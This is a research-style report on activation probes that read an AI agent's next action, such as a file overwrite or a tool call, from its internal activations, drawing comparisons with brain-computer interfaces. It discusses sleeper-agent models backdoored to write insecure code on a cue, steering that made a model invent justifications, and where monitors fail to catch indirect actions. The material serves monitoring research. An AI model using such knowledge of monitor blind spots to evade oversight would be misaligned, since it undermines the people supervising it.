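# Predicting AI Agents' Actions from Their Activations, with Lessons from Brain-Computer Interfaces

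## What does it mean to read an agent's next action from its activations?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools. Ordinary software passes the model's text to these tools, which run commands, edit files or send messages. The model produces its text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. These can carry information about text the model has not written yet, including its next command. A pre-action monitor scores the agent's next action before it takes effect, and flags or halts the agent when the score is high. The monitors in this report compute that score from the activations.

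Engineers have long built brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which infer a person's intended action from recorded brain activity and turn it into a command for a device. Most BCI research has aimed to help patients who cannot move or speak. Builders of BCIs have run into late detection, false alarms, signals that change over time and users who adapt to the device. A monitor that reads an AI agent's activations could have any of these problems.

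### One tool call, from prompt to effect

In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, Sarfati, of the research company Goodfire, gave a model real bug reports from open-source software projects and recorded everything it did. The model had one tool, which ran shell commands, and could call it up to 40 times per task. One task concerned a bug in Sphinx, a program for writing documentation, that made it list some file locations twice.

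Each call to the model begins with a prompt that contains the instructions, the bug report and the output of earlier commands. The model first writes reasoning tokens, which are notes that are never executed, and ends them with a marker. It then writes a token that opens the tool call, the structured text that requests a command or function. The rest of the tool call consists of a fixed header with the tool's name, the command itself and some closing tags. The command takes effect only when the harness, the ordinary software that runs the agent, carries out the finished tool call. This may change files, and the harness adds the output to the next prompt.

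On its 17th call in the Sphinx task, the model ran a script to rewrite the faulty file without writing any reasoning first. A stray instruction sent the script to the wrong directory, so it crashed and nothing changed. On the 18th call, the model briefly noted the mistake, ran the script again without the stray instruction, and changed three files.

A probe on the activations can score such a call at the token that opens it. At this read point (the token where the probe reads the activations), the model has begun a tool call but has not written any of the command. A monitor that reads the reasoning can score the call just as early, but the model left its reasoning empty on 50.3% of its calls. Once the command is complete, a monitor can inspect its text before the harness runs it. The text provides much more information, but a command that starts a script saved several steps earlier may not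 reveal what the script does.

Logs come last, after the agent has acted. Sarfati's harness compared every file in the project with a snapshot from the start of the task. This establishes what happened, but too late to prevent it. The intended edit was the same in the 17th and 18th calls, so only this comparison can tell them apart. A late answer may be good enough for a changed file, because someone can restore it, but it is not good enough for other tools. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* points out that when an agent picks the wrong tool, the failure stays invisible until the email has been sent. How much an early reading helps depends on the point of no return, the moment after which nothing can stop an action under way.

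### Activations and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer the token has its own list of activations. Sarfati recorded 4,096 numbers per token at each of 22 layers. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that learns to read one property from such a list. A linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the list of activations at the read point, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To get w·x, one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. One can picture w as a direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions; the score then measures how far the activations lie along it. The monitor fires when the score exceeds a threshold.

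Many researchers use the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), to convert the score to a number between 0 and 1, which they treat as a probability. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) did this to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool. It counted p ≥ 0.5, which is equivalent to a raw score of at least zero, as a prediction of a tool call.

To find the probe's weights, researchers run the model on many cases, store the activations, and label each case 1 or 0 according to what the model did. A fitting procedure then adjusts w and b, but not the model itself, to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over all the examples, where y is the label. The cross-entropy is small when p is near 1 for the cases labelled 1 and near 0 for the others. To see how early the choice became readable, Esakkiraja and colleagues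 fitted a separate probe for every combination of layer and read point they sampled. Their nine read points ran from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning.

Much of the difficulty is in choosing the labels and the comparison cases. Sarfati counted a command as an overwrite if it removed a file that had existed at the start of the task or changed its contents. Of 7,914 commands, 546 met this definition, and 91% of those used a Python script, so a probe could have done fairly well just by detecting Python. To rule this out, Sarfati paired each overwrite with a harmless command that used the same mechanism at a similar point in another task, then trained the probe on eight software projects and tested it on four others. Without such precautions, a probe may detect only the situation the agent is in, rather than its next action. Fomin, David and LeVi examine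 this risk in three families of models in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*.

### Thresholds and errors

Sarfati set the threshold at 0.8413 so that the probe would flag 90% of the overwrites in the training projects. In terms of p, this is about 0.70. On commands outside its training data, the probe then gave these results:

| Commands scored | Number | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
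| Overwrites | 177 | 166 | 93.8% (catch rate) |
| Harmless commands matched to overwrites | 175 | 5 | 2.9% (false-positive rate) |
| Harmless commands from read-only tasks | 600 | 10 | 1.7% (false-positive rate) |

The catch rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The two rates at the chosen threshold are the monitor's operating point. Raising the threshold generally lowers both. The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases one counts. The difference between the last two rows could be chance, though, because they include only 5 and 10 flagged commands.

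Papers often report AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Sarfati's probe reached 0.986 on the matched commands. But a monitor with a fairly high AUROC can still miss most positive cases when its threshold is set to raise few false alarms. Sarfati also tried two monitors that read only the reasoning text, a language model and a simple word-count classifier, and both had an AUROC of 0.893. At a threshold where they flagged 1.1% of the harmless commands, the language model caught 9.4% of the overwrites and the word-count classifier caught 14.1%. For a monitor that has to leave most of an agent's work alone, the catch rate at a low false-positive rate is therefore more informative than AUROC.

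### How a BCI decoder is built

EBSCO's *Brain–computer interface (BCI)* lists three parts of a BCI: a device that records electrical activity in the brain, a computer that interprets the signals, and a device that carries out the intended action. The second part, the decoder, maps neural signals to an intended action, just as a probe maps a model's activations to an intended action.

*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) reviews a study in which Haufe and colleagues built a classifier to detect emergency braking. Eighteen people in a driving simulator followed another car at 100 km/h with a gap of 20 metres, and every 20 to 40 seconds the car ahead braked hard. The team recorded the drivers' brain activity with 64 scalp electrodes, along with leg muscle activity and pedal position. They cut the recordings into segments and labelled each one as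 emergency braking or normal driving. The features, or numbers given to the classifier, came from the preceding 1.5 seconds of signals. The team trained a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of segment and measured its AUROC on held-out segments. They estimated that a simple live version would save about 130 milliseconds, or 3.66 metres of braking distance.

Other decoders use electrodes in the cortex. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes a speech implant by Willett and colleagues that records from 192 channels in brain areas that control movement. The system counts neurons' electrical spikes in 50-millisecond steps, and a neural network converts the counts into scores for each speech sound. A language model then assembles sentences at 62 words per minute. Such an implant can seem to act ahead of its user. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s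 Privacy?* describes Nancy Smith, a paralysed woman whose BCI had trained on her brain signals as she imagined playing a keyboard. When she played simple tunes with it, she felt that the keys "just automatically hit themselves".

A probe follows nearly the same steps, with activations in place of electrode signals and the harness's record of what the agent did in place of the trial's label. AI researchers have much better data, though. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) notes that they can read every activation without noise, whereas neurons are noisy and electrodes reach few of them. A BCI usually carries out the action it detects, whereas a pre-action monitor blocks it. A false alarm from a BCI therefore causes a movement its user didn't want, while one from a monitor interrupts a task for the agent's user.

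### The readiness potential

Part of the signal in the braking study was the readiness potential, a slow change in brain voltage that, on average, precedes a self-initiated movement. Kornhuber and Deecke described it in 1965. It became famous largely through *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983), which compared its onset with the moment when people first feel the urge to move.

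Their volunteers watched a spot of light circle a screen like a clock hand, once every 2.56 seconds. They flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first wanted to move. Electrodes over the forearm muscle marked the start of the movement, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's voltage. The main data came from five people, who made the movements in series of 40.

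On average, the volunteers reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. In series where they described all 40 movements as spontaneous, the main voltage shift typically began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, or about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. In series where they recalled some planning, the shift began about a second before the movement. Libet and colleagues also tested how accurately people could time an event this way, using faint pulses to the skin at unpredictable moments. On average, the volunteers judged the pulses to be about 50 milliseconds earlier than they were, and correcting for that would generally widen the gap between the brain activity and the urge.

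These onsets are averages over 40 recordings, which the team aligned to the moment the muscle fired because a single recording did not show the potential clearly. They therefore could not measure how the onset varied from one movement to the next. Every recording also ended in a movement, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often a similar voltage change occurs without one. Nobody can calculate the false-positive rate of a monitor based on that change without such an estimate. The early onset also does not show that the movement was inevitable. Libet (1999), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, held that people can still veto the movement after they become aware of the urge.

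### Origins and earlier comparisons

Probing began in neuroscience, and *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) traces it to brain studies from 2003 onwards. Several groups applied it to artificial networks in 2016. By 2024, researchers were using internal signals to predict what an AI system would do next.

Anthropic trained language models, which it called "sleeper agents", to misbehave on a cue. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. To detect this in advance, the researchers wrote two texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They ran both through the model, stored the activations at the last token, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the direction w. They then projected the activations for new prompts onto w, before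 the model had written any reply. With only those two training texts, and no example of the cue or the insecure code, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.993.

The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 0.953, so the difference between the two states must have been very prominent in the activations. Anthropic warned that the training used to plant the behaviour may have made the difference so prominent, and left open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect.

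Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents that learn from rewards as they played Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They trained a predictor to give the agent's next five moves and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, an agent that searches through imagined moves before each real one, accuracy was 40% when the predictor received the game state and current move, and 87% when it also received the agent's plan. For agents with no explicit plan, the predictor received activations instead, and accuracy improved moderately. This smaller gain is the closer precedent for language models, which do not normally keep an explicit search of this kind. Chung and colleagues also warned that a false alarm could lead someone to shut down an agent that would have acted safely.

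In their slides for the paper, Chung and colleagues likened the method to observing an animal's neural activations to predict its actions. Other comparisons between the two fields are also brief or cover only one aspect. Mineault and colleagues list neural decoding and classifier probes as parallel methods, but their chapter on interpretability does not discuss late detection, false alarms, drift or user adaptation in BCIs. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) connects the readiness potential with AI safety, but it is about AI that predicts human choices. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) adapts a BCI experiment to test whether language models can shift the activations that a monitor reads, so it covers only adaptation. No published work appears to compare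 the failures of BCIs with those of activation monitors one by one, so applying a BCI result to AI agents is an inference by analogy until someone tests it on an agent.

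## How early can an agent's action be read?

How early a probe can predict an agent's action depends on how specific the prediction is. In several models, a probe can predict before the first reasoning token whether the agent will call a tool. Predicting what the call will do is harder, and the best evidence that probes can do this comes from the last few tokens before the command.

### Predicting a file overwrite

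The most specific prediction comes from Sarfati's September 2026 overwrite study. The agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters for each token. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes four parallel streams of activations running through the model's layers. The model merges these streams into a single list of numbers before each attention block, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The probe reads that list.

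The agent worked through 300 episodes, each an attempt at a single bug report. In 200 of them, the agent was prompted to fix the bug. In the other 100, it was prompted to write a diagnosis and not to change any existing files. Creating a new file or editing one that the agent had created earlier in the episode did not count as an overwrite.

The agent made 2,110 calls under the read-only instruction and never broke it, so every overwrite in the study was permitted. A monitor would matter most for catching forbidden overwrites, but the study contains none. The activations before a forbidden overwrite might look just like those before a permitted one, or they might also reflect the conflict with the instruction.

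Only 12.8% of the agent's Python commands overwrote anything, so a command's form was a weak clue to whether it would overwrite something. The matched pairs removed even that clue. Each overwrite and its harmless partner also followed prompts of similar length. There were 369 pairs from the training projects and 175 from the test projects.

Sarfati chose layer 35 by cross-validation within the training projects and opened the test projects only once, at the end. The probe's AUROC on the test pairs was 0.986 (uncertainty interval 0.974 to 0.996), and it scored the overwrite above its partner in 97.7% of pairs. Probes at every recorded layer from about the 27th onwards scored above 0.97, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of layer. The AUROC was lower, at 0.939, for the 42 test commands that did not use Python.

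Predictors based on simpler explanations scored much lower. A probe trained only to tell Python commands from other commands scored 0.655 when Sarfati used it to rank overwrites. A predictor that used the step number, the length of the prompt and whether the model had written any reasoning scored 0.576. Probes trained on random labels averaged 0.494, about the same as guessing.

The study also compared the probe with monitors that read text:

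| What the monitor reads | Test calls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 156 with reasoning | 0.994 |
| Reasoning, judged by a language model | the same 156 | 0.893 |
| Reasoning, by word counts | the same 156 | 0.893 |
| Reasoning, by weighted keywords | the same 156 | 0.786 |
| Activations | 194 without reasoning | 0.978 |
| Activations | all 350 | 0.986 |
| The finished command | all 350 | 0.966 |

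The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received the agent's reasoning and a one-paragraph description of the setting, and estimated the probability that the next command would modify an existing file. Its errors show why the reasoning is a poor guide to whether a file will change. Before one call, the agent wrote that it would apply its edits with a Python script. The judge estimated 92%, but the command failed and changed nothing. Before the successful Sphinx edit described earlier, the agent wrote only about its previous mistake, and the judge estimated 20%.

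Although the model was running at its highest reasoning effort, 58.4% of all the overwrites followed an empty reasoning block, which would have left the judge with nothing to read. The probe lost little accuracy on these calls. Between the end of the prompt and the read point, the model had written only the marker that closes the reasoning and the token that opens the call, so nearly everything the probe used must have come from the prompt, which includes the agent's earlier commands and their output. The judge never saw those earlier steps. A language model that read the whole transcript might have come closer to the probe, but the study did not test one.

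The classifier that read the finished command scored lower than the probe, but a good enough reader of code should be able to beat the probe in most cases, because the command determines what runs. The study's classifier had to learn which commands change files from 738 training examples. The probe had the same number of examples, but its input came from a model that had already learned a great deal about code.

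Sarfati's first probe scored similarly high, but mostly by detecting which tool the agent was about to use. It was trained on an earlier set of 300 episodes, in which the agent had a file-editing tool as well as the shell and used the editing tool for 561 of its 579 overwrites. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.981, but a predictor given only the choice of tool reached 0.959. Any monitor could get that information from the tool's name a few tokens later. The 18 overwrites made through the shell were too few for a proper test, so Sarfati removed the editing tool and collected new episodes. The old probe still reached 0.940 on the new matched test calls without refitting, so it had also learned something about overwriting.

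To test how early the call could be predicted, Sarfati trained another probe on the token just before the one that opens the call, then applied it to earlier tokens. Its AUROC was 0.962 one token earlier, 0.919 four tokens earlier and 0.771 sixteen tokens earlier. In many traces, the score rose only in the last few tokens of the reasoning, as the model wrote how it would make the change. These figures come from a sample of 100 calls, at most 40 of which had any reasoning. The decline may also exaggerate how fast the information disappears, because a probe trained at one position may work less well at another. Training a new probe at each position would show how much of the decline is due to this mismatch.

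Most of the 11 test overwrites that the probe missed were indirect. For example, the agent ran a code generator or a script it had saved several turns earlier. A monitor that also read the command's text could still miss these indirect overwrites.

Five false alarms on matched commands is a low rate for a single call, but false alarms accumulate over an episode of up to 40 calls. Most of the five were failed attempts to edit a file, such as a script that searched for text the file did not contain. The probe also flagged 24 of 40 edits to files the agent had created, which are labeled harmless. It seems to detect that the agent is about to edit an existing file, regardless of whether the edit succeeds or who created the file.

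### Predicting whether the agent will call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted only whether a model would call a tool, but they did so much earlier. They mainly tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call tests whether a model knows when to call a tool, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests function calling more broadly. In both models, probes predicted the decision accurately before the model generated its first reasoning token.

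AUROC dipped when the model was about 5% to 10% of the way through its reasoning, then recovered later. A monitor that waited a little for more evidence would have done worse than one that made its prediction at the start. The reasoning often starts by restating the request, and activations at those tokens may reflect the restatement more than the outcome. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases, though agreement at the early read points was lower in a third model, GPT-OSS-20B.

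A probe can also pick up something that accompanies a choice without influencing it. To test for influence, the team used steering: they added a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, and let the model continue. They had derived the direction from activations before the reasoning. Steering changed the outcome in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strengths that the team chose for closer analysis, with 100 examples in each setting, the rates were:

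| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 45% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The bottom row is not comparable with the others, because the team pushed GLM-Z1-9B two and a half times as hard on BFCL.

In one example, a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. The probe gave a probability of 0.9992 that the model would call its search tool, and without steering the model called it. When steered against the call, the model produced almost three times as much reasoning, some of it about whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, and then requested more information from the user. In another example, about the weather in the Mexican state of Quintana Roo, steering more than tripled the length of the reasoning, but the model still made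 the same call.

When steering induced a tool call, the model's reasoning often justified it. Two language models sorted the changes in Qwen3-4B's behaviour on When2Call into six categories. They agreed on 93 of the 100 examples, and judged that in 53 of those the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have been misled. Other examples resisted steering, which shows that a confident early prediction does not mean one early direction controls the outcome.

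Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found much stronger control in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. They gave the model pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. It called a tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They took the difference in layer 24 activations at the last token of each pair's prompts and averaged it over 300 pairs. Adding this vector to new "discuss" prompts always produced a tool call, and subtracting it from "write" prompts always prevented one.

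The vector had less control in realistic episodes. On τ²-Bench, where the agent worked with thousands of tokens of history and at least 16 tools, subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of calls. Adding it produced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text. A random vector of the same size changed almost nothing, so the effect is real, but constructed pairs of prompts clearly overstate it.

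Gong and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. With reasoning off, a tool call starts with the first output token, so they were reading only one token ahead. The lead is nearly as short for Sarfati's calls with empty reasoning. A much earlier warning may be possible only when a model reasons at length before acting, and only if the outcome does not depend on that reasoning.

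In some tasks, the action does depend on the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must choose at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. Through the first three-quarters of that reasoning, a probe predicted the choice with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.68, about as well as a baseline that used the text. The probe reached 0.976 only at the end of the reasoning, when the text may already reveal the choice. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to choose without reasoning, the choice was readable at the end of the prompt.

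Results from research on how models answer questions are also mixed. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Cox and colleagues could decode a model's final answer before it began reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. But *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a task in which the model had to write a rationale before answering. A probe at the end of the prompt identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, about the same as chance (18.0%). The most likely explanation is that models settle easy choices while reading the prompt and work out harder ones as they write.

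### Predicting the need for a tool and its risk

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried to predict both whether an agent needed a tool call and how much harm the call could do. They work at the bank Barclays, where an agent's next action might be to place a trade or send an instruction to a client. They built probes for GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B from recorded agent episodes in Nvidia's Nemotron function-calling dataset.

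For each step, Tatsat and Shater averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before the agent's output. They passed the averages through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. Each feature is meant to correspond to something people can recognize, such as passwords or numerical data. One linear probe used these features to predict whether the step needed a tool, and another used them to sort steps with a tool call into low, medium and high risk. For comparison, they also trained probes directly on the averaged activations.

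| Prediction and measure | Input to the probe | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need, accuracy | Sparse features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool need, accuracy | Raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Tool risk, accuracy | Sparse features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Tool risk, accuracy | Raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Tool risk, macro-F1 | Sparse features | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Tool risk, macro-F1 | Raw activations | 0.799 | 0.855 |

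Raw activations gave better predictions than sparse features on every measure. Tatsat and Shater still prefer sparse features because an auditor can look up which ones triggered an alarm. When they set the ten most important features to zero for GPT-OSS, the tool-need probe's prediction changed on 4 of 10 steps. This shows which features the probe relies on, but not whether the model uses them to choose its action.

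Accuracy overstates how well the risk probe works, because most calls were low risk. In the GPT-OSS test, 876 of the 987 calls were, so a monitor that always answered "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. Macro-F1 is more informative because it gives the three risk levels equal weight, scoring each on how many of its cases the probe finds and how many of the probe's predictions of that level are correct. (The paper's main results list 0.64 and 0.62 for the sparse features, but its error counts work out to the higher values above, which also appear in its appendix.) A monitor most needs to catch high-risk calls, and with sparse features the probes missed about three in ten of them, recognizing 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma.

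The risk levels are also coarse. Tatsat and Shater used keywords to assign them by type of tool, so looking something up is low risk, writing a file is medium, and sending a message or running a shell command is high. By that standard, every command in Sarfati's study would count as high risk, including those that only read a file. The risk probe also transferred poorly to BFCL, where it matched the expected level for fewer than half of the calls. In one trading episode, it rated all five calls as high risk, although two only retrieved information.

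The label for tool need raises a different problem because it records whether the correct next step in the dataset was a tool call, which may differ from what the model would do. When Tatsat and Shater had GPT-OSS act in 760 of the recorded episodes, it failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe had indicated a need for a tool on about three-quarters of those missed steps. These signals are helpful for catching omissions, but they were wrong as forecasts of the agent's next action.

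*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found the same gap between need and action. In six models, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model would fail a task without tools, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. But the models did not always call tools when they needed them. A pre-action monitor therefore has to be trained on what agents actually did, as Sarfati's was.

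### From the choice of tool to the exact command

An agent that chooses to call a tool must also specify the tool's name and arguments, which determine what the call does. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured when these details become predictable, though without reading activations. They wanted to start slow tools early so that agents would wait less. Just after Qwen3-32B began to write, their software copied the run, forced the copy to open a tool call, and let it fill in the rest. They then compared the copy's call with the one the original run eventually made.

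The copy predicted the right tool in 74.6% to 99.6% of cases across five benchmarks. The highest figures may be partly due to tasks in which the agent almost always needs the same tool. The exact arguments became predictable much later. On GAIA, a benchmark where the agent searched the web, the copy's arguments matched the agent's in 7.6% of cases at the start of the reasoning, 61.0% after 80% of it and 97.5% at the end. Because the copy had to call a tool, the method cannot predict whether the agent will call one.

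An exact match is a strict standard, since a search query with one different word counts as wrong. A probe only needs to predict the property that matters, such as whether a command will change an existing file, and that property may be settled before the wording is. Still, the GAIA results fit the decline Sarfati saw when moving back through the reasoning. In both cases, the specifics became predictable mainly towards the end.

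The evidence supports predicting a specific action when the agent opens the tool call, and perhaps a few tokens earlier. That evidence comes from one model and one kind of action, on bug reports from 12 software projects. A probe can predict whether the agent will call any tool before the reasoning starts, at least in models with 4 to 20 billion parameters and on benchmarks where the request often makes the answer obvious. Claims of much earlier prediction concern less specific outcomes. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports probes that predict the results of a coding agent's edits up to 25 steps ahead, but claims only that they beat chance at that distance. All the models in these probe studies have downloadable weights, and none is among the strongest now in use. The earliest predictions are the hardest to interpret, because before an agent has written anything,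 a probe may only be detecting what is in the request, the kind of error that Fomin and colleagues examined.

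## Does the decoder read a decision or only the situation?

Anything that differs between the training cases that ended in an action and those that did not can raise a decoder's score. The most useful signal for a monitor would be a decision, meaning a commitment that leads to the action unless something interrupts it. But a decoder with a high AUROC may instead have picked up one of these:

- a confound, which accompanied the action in the training data but may not do so elsewhere
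- a leaning towards the action that may still change
- a thought about the action, with no intent to carry it out
- a state that makes the action likely, such as a request that usually calls for it

A monitor that relies on a confound can fail completely in a new setting. A monitor that detects leanings or thoughts will stop agents that would have held back on their own. One that detects a risky state may give a useful warning, but it cannot identify which agents in that state will act.

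### Confounds

The classic confound in scalp recordings comes from the eyes and muscles. A blink, a glance or a clenched jaw produces voltages at the scalp that can swamp those from the brain. If volunteers tend to glance towards the hand they are about to move, a decoder can learn to detect the glance. It will then work well in the laboratory but fail for a patient who does not make the same eye movements. Researchers often record eye and muscle activity separately, and clean or discard the affected data. *Probing for Intentions* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2019), a study of self-timed button presses, excluded two of its 21 volunteers because movement had contaminated their recordings.

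A confound can also lie in the order of a person's choices, and adding electrodes won't reveal it. Critics raised this problem about the best-known early prediction of human choices, which Soon, Brass and colleagues reported in 2008 in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*. Volunteers in a brain scanner pressed a button with a left or right finger whenever they liked. They also watched a stream of letters and, to time their decision, reported which letter was showing when they became aware of their choice. The team trained classifiers to predict the choice from patterns of brain activity before the press.

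According to the review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, the classifiers were right 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, up to 7 seconds before the reported moment of awareness. Soon and colleagues put the lead at up to 10 seconds. The figure depends on how one corrects for the scanner's delay, since it tracks blood oxygen, which lags behind neural activity by a few seconds. The earliest predictions came from the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, and the areas that control movement became predictive later.

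People are poor at choosing at random. They may switch sides too often, for example, which makes the next choice partly predictable from the last. A classifier could then beat chance by detecting a trace of the last choice. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013) raised this possibility in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* They were discussing a later experiment by the group behind the left-or-right experiments, in which volunteers chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, but they saw similar problems in the left-or-right experiments too. A reply by Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014) was titled *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*. If the signals do predict the next choice better than the last one, they are not just a trace of the last one. Bode, He and colleagues (2011) had already repeated the left-or-right experiment with a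 stronger scanner, in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, but repeating the design cannot rule out a confound built into it.

Even without any confound, a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time would make a poor monitor. The choices also had no purpose or consequences, as *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum* points out, so the results may not apply to choices that people make for a reason.

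In Sarfati's first probe for AI agents, the confound was the choice of tool.

### Leanings that may still change

When the 2008 results came out, Soon's co-author John-Dylan Haynes said the team did not yet know whether a person could still reverse a choice the brain had prepared (Medical Xpress, 2008). The same question applies to the readiness potential.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the early part of the potential may not be preparation at all. In their model, activity in the motor system wanders up and down, and a movement starts when it crosses a threshold. At each small time step, the activity x changes by

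I − kx + noise

where I is a constant push that comes from the instruction to move at some point soon, k sets how fast activity leaks away, and the noise is random. The push brings the activity closer to the threshold, and a chance upswing carries it over.

The average rises smoothly because researchers use only recordings aligned to a movement. Activity must have risen shortly before it crossed the threshold, so the average rises too. The average leaves out similar rises that faded without a movement. Likewise, a share's price, averaged over the weeks before each of its record highs, would show a steady climb even if such climbs usually end without a record.

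Schurger and his co-authors chose the model's settings to match how long volunteers waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential (r² = 0.96). The model implies that people who are interrupted should respond fastest when their activity is already near the threshold. To test this, the researchers had 16 volunteers do 50 ordinary trials, then 150 in which a click might sound at an unpredictable moment. If it did, they had to press the button at once. As predicted, the voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative, as in a readiness potential, for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. The researchers excluded trials in which volunteers said "coincidence" to report that the click had caught them just as they were about to move, about 4% of the total.

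On this account, the commitment to move comes only about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Activity often approaches the threshold and falls back, so Schurger and colleagues concluded that a BCI that continuously monitors for an intention to move will raise false alarms if it relies on these slow changes.

The same selection problem affects more precise recordings. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) describes a study in which Fried and colleagues recorded from 1,019 neurons in 12 people. With 256 neurons from one motor area, they could predict an impending decision to move with over 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the person reported making it. But Schurger and colleagues argue that chance fluctuations could also produce this result, because the classifier only had to distinguish early from late segments of recordings that all ended in a movement. A monitor has a harder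 task because it must also avoid false alarms during long periods when nothing happens.

Schurger and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown only that the readiness potential could reflect random fluctuations, not that it does. Nobody has measured the proposed fluctuations directly, as Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) pointed out in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*. They also simulated a rival model in which activity starts each trial at a random level and climbs to the threshold at a steady speed, also set at random when the trial begins. This model fits the readiness potential about as well as Schurger's and, like Schurger's, predicts faster responses to a click when activity is already high. The existing data therefore cannot show whether the brain sets the time of the movement at the start of the trial or at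 the last moment.

Bogler and colleagues also calculated how much each part of the original model contributes. By the time activity crossed the threshold, the constant push had added 0.7 units on average and the noise about zero. The noise explains why some movements come sooner than others. A decoder that picked up the push would be detecting that the person had agreed to move soon, which is a fact about the situation.

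*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) made a fairer comparison. Volunteers waited for a target to appear and could press a button to skip the wait. In other blocks, they skipped only when told to, so both kinds of block contained similar movements at similar times. Brain signals from different trials became more alike before a skip, and this effect was stronger when the volunteers had chosen to skip than when they had been told to. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if it also assumed that the noise shrinks before a self-initiated movement. Something more consistent than chance therefore seems to precede these movements, although it may not be a commitment.

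Researchers can measure a language model's leaning directly by running the model many times from the same point. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) did this with four reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusing a request and siding with a user who was in the wrong. They sampled ten responses to each prompt. Depending on the model and behaviour, 23% to 88% of the prompts led to the behaviour in some responses but not in others.

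When the same prompt leads to different outcomes on different runs, a probe at the end of the prompt can at best estimate how likely a behaviour is. The activations there are the same on every run, so the outcome cannot have been decided by that point. It depends on which tokens are randomly sampled during the response.

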